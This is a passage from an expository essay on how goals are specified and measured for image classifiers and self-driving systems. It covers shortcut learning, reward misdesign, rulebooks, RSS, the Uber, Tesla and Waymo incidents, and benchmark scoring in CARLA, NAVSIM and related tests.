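A classifier can also give the right answer by relying on something other than the object. A *pickelhaube* is a spiked German helmet, and ImageNet's pictures of it often show a soldier in uniform. People tend to say the uniform is the main object, but models still answer "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues think the models probably learned that pictures with this label often contain uniforms, while pictures labelled "military uniform" seldom contain the helmet. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what people meant by it is often called a *shortcut* or spurious correlation.

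The CoinRun agent's habit of running right was a similar shortcut. Vasudevan and colleagues attributed 13.8% of their model's remaining mistakes to such shortcuts. In one, the model mistook a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel. The ten most similar training pictures all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. In another, it labelled a picture of a desk, a mouse and a monitor "desktop computer", though no computer was in view.

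To test whether the models relied on an object's surroundings, Volkov and colleagues cut out every labelled object, which gave 96,051 small pictures, and tested the models again. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% to 58.0%, while Gemma 4, a general model from Google DeepMind, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, which put it slightly ahead. The missing surroundings don't fully explain these results, because many of the cut-outs were tiny and EVA-02 had learned from full-sized pictures. When the researchers used only objects they could separate cleanly from the others, and included as much background as possible in each picture, EVA-02 led again, by 77.8% to 65.8%.

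Relying on an object's surroundings to recognise it is sometimes useful. A sink full of dirty plates is good evidence of a dishwasher nearby, which would help someone estimating which homes have one, but not a repair robot that needs to find the machine's door. A system that relies on the plates and one that recognises the machine itself may earn the same score on a fixed set of test pictures, so designers can't tell from the score which task their system is fit for.

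Some cues are invisible to people. Tsipras and colleagues note that changes to a picture's pixels too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give an arbitrary wrong answer. How much this matters also depends on the use. It would matter a great deal to a company that has to block banned images, because people trying to upload them have a reason to look for such changes. It would matter much less to someone sorting an album.

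### Which objects matter to a car?

A car's *object detector* finds the vehicles, people and obstacles around the car and draws a box around each. Researchers usually grade it by *average precision*, which combines the share of its detections that are real objects with the share of real objects that it detects. Missing a distant parked car affects the score as much as missing a car braking hard just in front.

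Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed to grade a detector by how much its errors change what the car would do. They trained a planner, a neural network that predicts where a car will go next from the objects around it, on the recorded movements of vehicles in Boston and Singapore. They then ran it twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's. Let P(x) be the probability that the planner gives to each future position x in the first case, and Q(x) its probability in the second. The score, which they call PKL, adds up

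P(x)·log(P(x) / Q(x))

over all positions and over several moments in the next few seconds. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher is worse.

In a simplified case with two options, suppose that with the true objects the planner gives 90% to driving on and 10% to stopping. If the detector reports a non-existent car straight ahead, the planner might switch to 10% and 90%, which gives

0.9·log(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1·log(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.76

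using natural logarithms. If the non-existent car is parked off to one side, the planner might barely move, to 88% and 12%, and the score is about 0.002. Average precision would count both as one false report.

The researchers compared their measure, PKL, with the nuScenes Detection Score, which experts had designed for driving. That score gives half its weight to average precision and half to how accurately the detector estimates properties such as an object's position, size, heading and speed. The researchers created pairs of flawed detections that the two measures ranked differently and asked people which was more dangerous. In 730 responses on 75 scenes, people's answers matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. Some participants' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task, so the figure is only a rough guide.

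PKL still requires a choice of goal. Its planner learned from recorded driving, so whatever those drivers paid attention to becomes the standard. PKL also measures how much a plan changes, not how much harm the change would do. A leading detector of the time scored best in a scene where it reported several people who did not exist. The car was waiting at a traffic light, and the false detections made no difference to that. But Philion and colleagues point out that an automated taxi has to notice people on the pavement, so these errors could matter for a taxi.

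Later work made the dependence on the planner explicit. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such scores change when the planner does, and recommends testing the planner first and comparing detectors only under the same one. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) adds a further judgement by scoring how critical each detected object is and using that score to decide which objects reach the planner.

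Researchers can test whether planner-based scores predict driving better than ordinary ones. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors, one at a time, into the same simulated car and had it drive 36 routes. They checked how closely each detection score tracked how well the car drove. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

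| How the detector was graded | Match with overall driving score | Match with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The ordinary measures predicted how well the car would drive better than the two planner-based measures did. This supports the view that recognition can stand alone, since average precision ignores where the car is going. The evidence is limited, because Schreier and colleagues tested only 16 detectors, all with one planner, and used planner-based measures simpler than PKL. Average precision may also do well because detectors that improve tend to improve at everything. If so, it would be less useful for comparing two detectors that make different kinds of mistakes.

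The researchers also tried giving nearby objects more weight. Average precision then matched the number of collisions more closely, at 0.955, but matched the overall driving score less closely. They explain that the weighting favours cautious cars, which hit fewer things but complete less of their routes. To choose between the weighted and unweighted scores, somebody has to decide how much of its route a car may give up to avoid a collision.

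## Can a car drive well before anyone has defined good driving?

Unlike chess, driving has no built-in objective, so somebody has to decide what counts as driving well, including how to balance progress against collisions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a full measure of driving might include: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everybody outside the car. The people with a stake include passengers, cyclists, pedestrians, residents, taxi companies, manufacturers and regulators, and the weight their interests deserve may differ between regions. To train a car by reward, a designer has to combine all of this into a single number.

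Even progress, which looks like the easiest item, is hard to reward well. If a designer rewards the share of the route that the car has covered, a taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway earns the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Obedience to the law is harder still, because fines, hours in court and time in prison have no common unit.

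Putting safety first isn't enough to define good driving, because Russell and Norvig's strictly safe car would stay in the garage. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) reaches the same conclusion using the example of a car on a busy highway with others on every side. The car can't guarantee that the others won't hit it, whatever it does, and forbidding it to get into that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

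Researchers have not agreed on definitions either. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no standard definition of safety, progress or comfort for driving rewards. Many of the rewards they reviewed give the same penalty for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and nine publications leave out comfort. Some measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination.

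### Preferring a crash to a parked car

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training cars by reward. In 13 of them, and arguably two more, the reward included shaping (extra rewards meant to help the car learn), such as points for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or not changing lanes. Good drivers often do these things, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. The reviewers examined eight of the 13 papers closely and found that none separated shaping from the rewards that expressed the goal. Nor did any offer a guarantee, such as Ng and colleagues' theorem provides, that shaping would leave the best policy unchanged.

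The reviewers then checked whether the rewards agreed with the obvious human preference for staying parked over crashing. For nine papers, they had enough detail to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total.

It is easy to write such a reward by accident. Suppose progress over the whole route earns 100 points and a crash costs 40. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 40 = 10 points, and a parked car gets 0. If a crash costs 200 instead, the order is right, because crashing halfway now brings −150. But the reward may still tolerate far too much risk. To find out how much, let p be the chance of finishing the route, and set the average result of driving equal to the result of staying parked:

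100p − 150(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 0.6, so a 40% chance of crashing halfway is acceptable under this reward. Ten trips on a 10 km route at that rate would mean six complete trips and four crashes, or one crash every 20 km over 80 km of driving.

Dividing the 200-point crash penalty by the 10 points the car earns per kilometre gives the same figure more quickly. The car breaks even if it crashes once every 20 km. If the designers wanted at least 100,000 km between crashes, they would have to set the penalty at a million points.

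Knox and colleagues applied this test to the nine reward functions and found that none required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still score as well as a parked car. They estimated the crash rate for drunk teenagers roughly, by assuming that drinking multiplies the risk of a crash by 37. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. But the estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to change the result for the other eight.

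Under these rewards, a car that could always finish the route safely would do best by finishing it rather than crashing on purpose, whether a crash lost it 40 points or a million. The size of the penalty matters for a car that sometimes fails, because it determines which risks are worth taking. Setting the penalty correctly is more important for less reliable cars.

### Would a harsh penalty stop the car from learning?

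A designer might defend a low crash penalty by arguing that a realistic one would teach the car not to move. A car that is still learning and crashes every 5 km earns 50 points between crashes. If each crash loses it 200 points, it scores higher by staying parked, and then it never learns to drive. With a penalty of 40 points, it would still score higher by driving, so it would keep practicing.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers could begin with a car that already drives tolerably, or could treat the low penalty as temporary shaping. The penalty would start small and rise as the car improved, until it reflected how much risk people accept. The earlier, lower values would then no longer affect which policy was best. They did not try this, and they leave it to later work to show that cars can learn from rewards that pass their tests.

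Their reply keeps the goal separate from the car's ability by distinguishing the reward that defines the task from the reward used at a given point in training. The task reward stays fixed, but the training reward has to change as the car improves, so whoever sets it needs to know how well the car drives.

Few researchers seem to have made this distinction. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error, training a car, watching it drive and adjusting the reward until they were satisfied. In one sense, their cars learned to drive acceptably before anyone had written down what that meant. The researchers could recognise acceptable driving, and their judgement made up for what the reward left out.

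The designers had fitted the reward to one learning algorithm, and probably to short training runs, so it may encourage different behavior after longer training or in a situation that nobody watched. The reward also gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in any comparison with others. The reviewers make an exception when watching the car changes the designers' minds about what they want, since the new reward then describes the goal better.

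They also suggest choosing the weights by expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. A designer could compare that with the value of the fuel or time a riskier route would save. A public body would then supply the most important weight, but somebody would still have to assign a dollar value to frightening a passenger.

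### Rules in order of priority

Another approach is to put rules in order of priority, which avoids setting an exchange rate between safety and progress. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method of this kind that their company, nuTonomy, used in its self-driving cars. They call the ordered set of rules a *rulebook*. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the car complies fully. For example, a rule about a speed limit might count the seconds the car spends above it, and a rule about injuries might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. When a car can't obey every rule, the scores help it choose the least bad violation. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a rule of higher priority.

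Suppose a stationary van partly blocks the car's lane, and the car has three options:

| | Gets past the van | Stays in its lane | Leaves a wide gap beside the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops behind the van | No | Yes | No |
| Squeezes past | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crosses the line to go around | Yes | No | Yes |

Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority in this example. The car crosses the line if keeping a wide gap ranks above staying in the lane, and passes within the lane with a smaller gap if the order is reversed. If neither rule ranks above the other, the rulebook permits both paths and the manufacturer chooses. When Censi and colleagues swapped the order of the two rules in tests of nuTonomy's planning software, the planned path changed accordingly. This supports Bostrom's point that a search for good plans can serve any goal.

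The ranking of rules also affects how the car crashes when it cannot avoid a collision. In another test, the researchers made two vehicles suddenly appear in the planner's input, about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane and both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. With one rule against all collisions, it planned to swerve into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The researchers then ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions. With this change, the car planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side of the road, although this meant a faster impact.

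Planning software can't determine whether avoiding blame should matter more than making a crash less severe. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top but consider every other priority open to discussion, and they don't think engineers should settle the ones that concern safety and liability. Their rulebooks for cars driving in a limited area had only about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

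A strict ranking of rules that puts avoiding injury first can also stop the car from driving at all, because every trip carries some risk of injury. To prevent this, designers have to decide which risks are small enough for the top rule to ignore.

### What counts as a safe distance?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for deciding which risks a car may take. The car must never cause an accident, but it isn't required to avoid every one. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical conditions, starting from five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more about breaking safety down into conditions that people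 can check than about how to drive safely.

For two cars driving in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
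- B is the most the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The researchers prove that if the rear car responds in this way whenever the gap becomes too small, it will never hit the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

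The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of B. Assuming that the front car might stop instantly would make the guarantee hold for any amount of braking, but the gap in the example would grow to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

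RSS applies to any car, however its makers taught it to drive, so this part of the goal is independent of the method. But a parked car also satisfies the rules, so designers need another objective to get the car to its destination. Few designers had tried combining RSS with such an objective by 2024, when Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading system trained by reward that used RSS.

### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

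Accident and recall reports give some idea of how ability and goals fail on real roads. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

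The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber's designers had also not accounted for jaywalkers.

Up to this point the car had lacked ability, but what it did next followed from a decision about what to avoid. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had included this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Even after the delay, the software was designed to brake as hard as it could only if that would prevent the crash altogether, not if it would just make the crash less severe. In the terms of Elkan's rule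 for weighing errors, Uber had penalised needless braking heavily and relied on the human operator to deal with real emergencies. The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave this as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing causes.

Uber later changed both parts of the design, so that the software kept an object's history when its classification changed and braked as hard as its limits allowed even if it could only soften a crash. According to Uber, the new software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). If that is right, better perception would probably have saved her without any change to the emergency rules, which mattered that night because perception had failed.

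### Tesla's rolling stops

In January 2022, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars because their software could drive through some stop signs without stopping. Tesla had designed them to do this, according to its report to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). At a junction where every road had a stop sign, a car could continue at up to 5.6 mph. It could do so only if the owner had switched the function on, visibility was good, no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists were nearby, and no road into the junction had a speed limit above 30 mph.

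The dispute was over whether good driving includes a complete stop at an empty junction. The report does not describe the car as failing at anything it was designed to do, and Tesla knew of no crashes. The report says that skipping the stop may increase the risk of a collision, while Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying "there were no safety issues". Tesla turned the function off with a software update after two meetings with the regulator.

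A year later, Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla had recalled all 362,758 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" software. The examples of unsafe behaviour again included not coming to a complete stop, as well as driving straight on from a turn-only lane, which Tesla presumably never wanted. An observer could not tell whether a car that rolls through a stop sign is following its instructions or failing to follow them.

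### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its lights flashing. Waymo's robotaxis stopped, but some set off again too soon. The company's December 2025 recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, covers 3,067 vehicles and attributes the fault to a conflict between two aims. The cars were supposed to stop for school buses, but Waymo had also designed them to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. If the software classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, the car could drive on to clear the way.

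Waymo says the feature had not caused this behaviour until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classed a car as being in the way when it should have stayed still. In rulebook terms, getting out of the way was wrongly ranked above waiting for the bus, but this made no difference while the software seldom detected a conflict between the two rules. The change in prediction revealed a mistake in the cars' goal. Waymo corrected the order in November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

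The incidents continued after the correction. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations in Austin by late January 2026. The NTSB describes one case that month in which the car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The car seems to have had the right goal in this case, but it relied on the assistant to establish the facts.

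In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The cars didn't necessarily get worse, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, while the regulator's earlier investigation continued for almost a year after the correction. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. But if the correction worked as described, the incidents must have had other causes besides the order of the two rules. NHTSA will look for those causes and consider whether the correction was adequate.

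Waymo and the Austin school district also judge the cars by different standards. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News he was confident the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had once committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That total alone can't show which is safer, because human drivers encounter far more school buses than Waymo's cars do. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, regardless of how human drivers behaved. A car that very rarely passes a stopped bus could meet Waymo's standard and still be unacceptable to the district.

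## What do driving benchmarks count as driving well?

Waymo and the Austin school district could each keep their own standard of good driving, but researchers who build a driving benchmark have to choose one before they score anything and write it as a formula that a computer can apply to thousands of scenes. They also have to decide whether the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, will steer a car during the test.

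### Matching a recording or steering a car

In an *open-loop* test, researchers give the planner sensor data from one moment in a recording of a person driving and ask where the car should go over the next few seconds. They measure how far the planned path is from the one the person took, then repeat this for another moment in the recording. The plan never controls the car, so even after a bad plan, the next test starts from where the person actually was.

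In a *closed-loop* test, a simulated car follows the plan for a fraction of a second, and the planner then plans again from wherever the car ends up. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced a large benchmark with both kinds of test. In its closed-loop tests, the other road users either react to the car or repeat their recorded movements, in which case they sometimes drive into it.

Suppose a planner always drifts 10 cm to the right per second. In an open-loop test, its path is off by 10, 20 and 30 cm after one, two and three seconds. The average error is 20 cm, lower than that of every planner in the 2023 comparisons below. In a closed-loop test the drift accumulates, and after 15 seconds the car is 1.5 metres too far to the right and partly out of its lane.

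The two tests also set different goals. An open-loop score treats one person's choice as the right answer, so a planner that passes a parked van a second later than the person did scores lower, even if both choices are equally safe.

### A planner without cameras

For several years, researchers mostly compared planners with open-loop tests on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received no view of the road. Its input was 21 numbers giving the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its paths over three seconds averaged 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 for the best camera-based planner in the comparison.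 They collided in 0.19% of samples, against 0.14% for that planner, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. The researchers call their network "an impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the recent positions, which could have carried information about the road because they came from a human driver who was looking at it. The average error was still only 0.35 metres. They explain that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows cars driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually right. When they fed blank images to VAD, a camera-based planner, it could no longer detect anything, but its plans hardly changed.

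Li and colleagues then counted how often each planned path crossed the edge of the road, which the usual measures did not include. The network without cameras crossed it in 2.93% of cases and UniAD, a camera-based planner, in 1.59%, although UniAD's paths were further from the human driver's on average. The added measure thus showed a benefit of using cameras that average distance from the human driver's path did not.

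### When the two tests disagree

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared planners on nuPlan's open-loop and closed-loop tests. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the closed-loop figures here are from tests where other traffic reacts to the planner's car.

| Planner | Closed-loop | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 77 | 38 |
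| PDM-Open | 54 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 92 | 84 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 80 | 100 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old, keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. It drove better than every learned planner in the study but predicted human paths badly. PDM-Open, a small network whose only inputs are the centre line of its route and the car's recent motion, predicted human paths best. It drove poorly because its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

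The planner PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths, simulates each one and picks the highest-scoring. PDM-Hybrid takes that path and uses a learned network to correct only the part more than two seconds ahead. It replans before the simulated car reaches that part, so the two planners drive identically. The correction still doubled the open-loop score. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked entries by the average of the open-loop score and two closed-loop scores.

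The human driver's path gets a closed-loop score of only 80, partly because the simulator's steering sometimes drifts off the path it is given. PDM-Closed allows for this drift. It also chooses among its candidates with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's, so its designers had in effect given it the benchmark's goal. IDM may have had an advantage too, since the simulated traffic follows a similar formula, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out.

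Despite these results, some researchers kept using open-loop tests, which are much quicker to run. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that the problem is the choice of scenes and measures. Later benchmarks have tried harder scenes, better measures and more closed-loop driving.

### The price of a collision in CARLA

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for closed-loop driving. Its original driving score for a route is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. *TransFuser* (2022) lists the factors as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle scores 0.60.

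Multiplying these factors gives odd results. Running two red lights lowers the score to 0.49, which is slightly worse than the score for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits ten pedestrians while completing half its route scores 0.0005, which is higher than the 0 given to a car that stays parked. The score ranks these two cars in the wrong order, so it fails the test that Knox and colleagues applied to training rewards.

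The leaderboard's organisers set the factors in advance. *Safety2Drive* (2025) describes such coefficients as based on severity, which explains their order but not their sizes. Other researchers have sometimes changed the factors. The creators of Longest6, a set of CARLA routes, removed the stop-sign penalty by setting its factor to 1, according to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024).

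The formula can also reward a car for giving up. Suppose a car hits another vehicle at the end of every tenth of its route. If it finishes, it has had ten collisions and scores

1 × 0.60¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

If it stops after a fifth of the route, it has had two collisions and scores

0.2 × 0.60² = 0.072

A car that stops early scores twelve times as much as one that keeps going, although both drive equally badly while moving. Once a car has covered more than 60% of a route, it scores higher by stopping than by finishing with one more vehicle collision, because the collision takes away 40% of the score.

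This problem also arose in practice. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that agents on version 2.0 of the leaderboard often benefited from stopping early to avoid further penalties. The best score on that version was only 6.8 out of 100, partly because it had added harder situations, such as opening car doors and emergency vehicles. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) notes that version 2.0 scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

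Version 2.1 changed the penalty to encourage cars to finish. *Safety2Drive* gives a newer form, in which the infractions add up instead of multiplying:

1 / (1 + Σ c·n)

Here n is the number of infractions of each type and c is that type's coefficient, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. The table shows both forms applied to the car that crashes in every tenth of its route.

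| | Factors multiplied | Infractions added |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes, with ten collisions | 0.006 | 0.125 |
| Stops after a fifth, with two collisions | 0.072 | 0.083 |

With the new penalty, a car that crashes at a steady rate always raises its score by continuing. But a car that stops after 60% of its route with no infractions still scores 0.60, slightly more than the 0.59 for a car that finishes with a single collision. Later collisions also lower the score less than they did under the old formula. The tenth reduces the penalty factor from 0.137 to 0.125, a drop of about 9%, whereas the old formula cut the score by 40% for each collision.

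Bench2Drive, a newer closed-loop benchmark built on CARLA, uses 220 short routes, so a car has less time to accumulate infractions on each. It has two sets of rules. One multiplies the score by 0.70 whenever a car drives too slowly, while the other reports speed separately and allows more time. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the stricter rules and 73.86 under the looser ones.

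### NAVSIM's combined score

*NAVSIM* (2024) presents a compromise between the two kinds of test. The planner sees a real recorded scene and gives one path for the next four seconds. A simulated car then follows that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. As *S2Planner* (2026) notes, nobody asks the planner again, so the test doesn't show how it would recover from its own mistakes. But the score depends on what happens to the car, and not on whether it copied the human driver. The score for each scene is

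NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

Every part lies between 0 and 1, and *ReactDrive* (2026) explains what they measure:

- NC is whether the car avoids collisions that are its own fault.
- DAC is whether it stays on the drivable part of the road.
- TTC is whether it keeps enough time between itself and a possible collision.
- EP is how far it gets along its route.
- C is comfort, based on acceleration and turning.

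In NAVSIM, a car that stands still safely and comfortably when it could have moved scores 7 out of 12, or 58%, with 5 points for safety, 2 for comfort and none for progress. The same car would score zero in CARLA. A car that makes full progress but drives off the road can score zero in NAVSIM, whereas CARLA's penalty factors never reduce a score to zero.

The weights 5, 5 and 2 began as part of nuPlan's definition of good driving and are now used to train planners. Dauner and colleagues modelled PDM-Closed's scoring function on nuPlan's measures, and PDM-Closed used it to choose among its candidate paths. NAVSIM then adopted the function to grade planners, and it also measures their progress against what PDM-Closed could achieve in the same scene. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes DrivoR, a camera-based planner that uses NAVSIM's default weights in training.

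This score had no separate penalty for running a red light. Version 2 added one, along with terms for driving in the permitted direction, keeping to the lane and further aspects of comfort (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). Version 2 also does not penalize a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene, so what counts as good driving again depends partly on the recording.

The best planners of 2026 score almost as high as people on version 1. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) lists 93.8 for RAP-DINO and 93.7 for DrivoR, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. The human drivers got full marks for safety and lost nearly all their points for making less progress than PDM-Closed could have. The benchmark therefore penalizes them for driving that may have been cautious or just unhurried.

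Löwens and colleagues also tested whether a planner needs to see the traffic to score well. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored memories of earlier drives through the same places, which could show the road layout but not the current traffic. After some retraining, the planner scored 91.1. It scored 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories, and a car that kept its speed and direction constant scored 20.7. NAVSIM had therefore removed the easy scenes that inflated planners' scores on nuScenes, but it still hardly tested whether a planner could react to other road users. The planner with memories drove more cautiously, which was usually enough to avoid trouble over four seconds. The same change caused a much larger drop on Bench2Drive, where cars drive longer routes and have to respond to what happens.

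NAVSIM may still be a useful guide to closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues compared published results for eight planners and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, where 1 means identical rankings. They found no reliable relation between Bench2Drive results and the older measure, distance from the human path, among seven planners. Eight planners is a small sample, and there were exceptions. SafeDrive had the best safety scores and came third on NAVSIM, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to penalties for driving too slowly. But the Bench2Drive scores they used follow looser rules that leave out such penalties, so SafeDrive must have lost points in some other way, such as by running out of time.

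### Asking people which path is better

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) uses human judgement instead of a single set of weights. It contains 4,021 short recordings, about 12 hours in total, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. People rated possible paths for the car, and a planner scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. Unlike in an ordinary open-loop test, more than one path can count as good.

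The raters could weigh progress against comfort in each situation, so nobody had to write down how much of one is worth a loss of the other. Waymo still had to decide how to combine the results. According to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), the final score averages the scores for eleven categories of situation, so each category counts equally however common it is on the road. The same paper lists SimWAM at 7.84 and FROST-Drive at 7.856 among the ten best published results on the hidden test. That gap is so small that weighting the categories differently might reverse the order.

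This is also still an open-loop test, and a sensible path that resembles none of the rated ones may get a low score.

### A driver with adjustable goals

All these benchmarks fix one definition of good driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that accepts many definitions. This is the best evidence from driving that capability can be separated from the choice of goal. Their simulator, Gigaflow, fills road maps with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by copies of one neural network. Like AlphaZero, the network learned by practising with copies of itself, without any data from human driving.

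Each road user earns reward for reaching its destination and for staying aligned with its lane. It loses reward for collisions, running red lights and accelerating too sharply. Each road user has different weights for these rewards and penalties, and the network receives the weights as input. The network therefore learned to drive cautiously when the weights penalized risk heavily and aggressively when they did not. After training, a user can change the same network's driving style by changing the reward weights.

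Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised planners on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. These benchmarks score driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalise running a red light and rewards progress. A policy that does well on all three must have skill that doesn't depend on one scoring rule.

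When the policy drove among copies of itself, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers cover about 800,000 km per police-reported crash, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025). The two figures aren't comparable because the simulated cars didn't have to interpret camera images and shared the road only with cars driven by the same policy.

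### What the weights leave out

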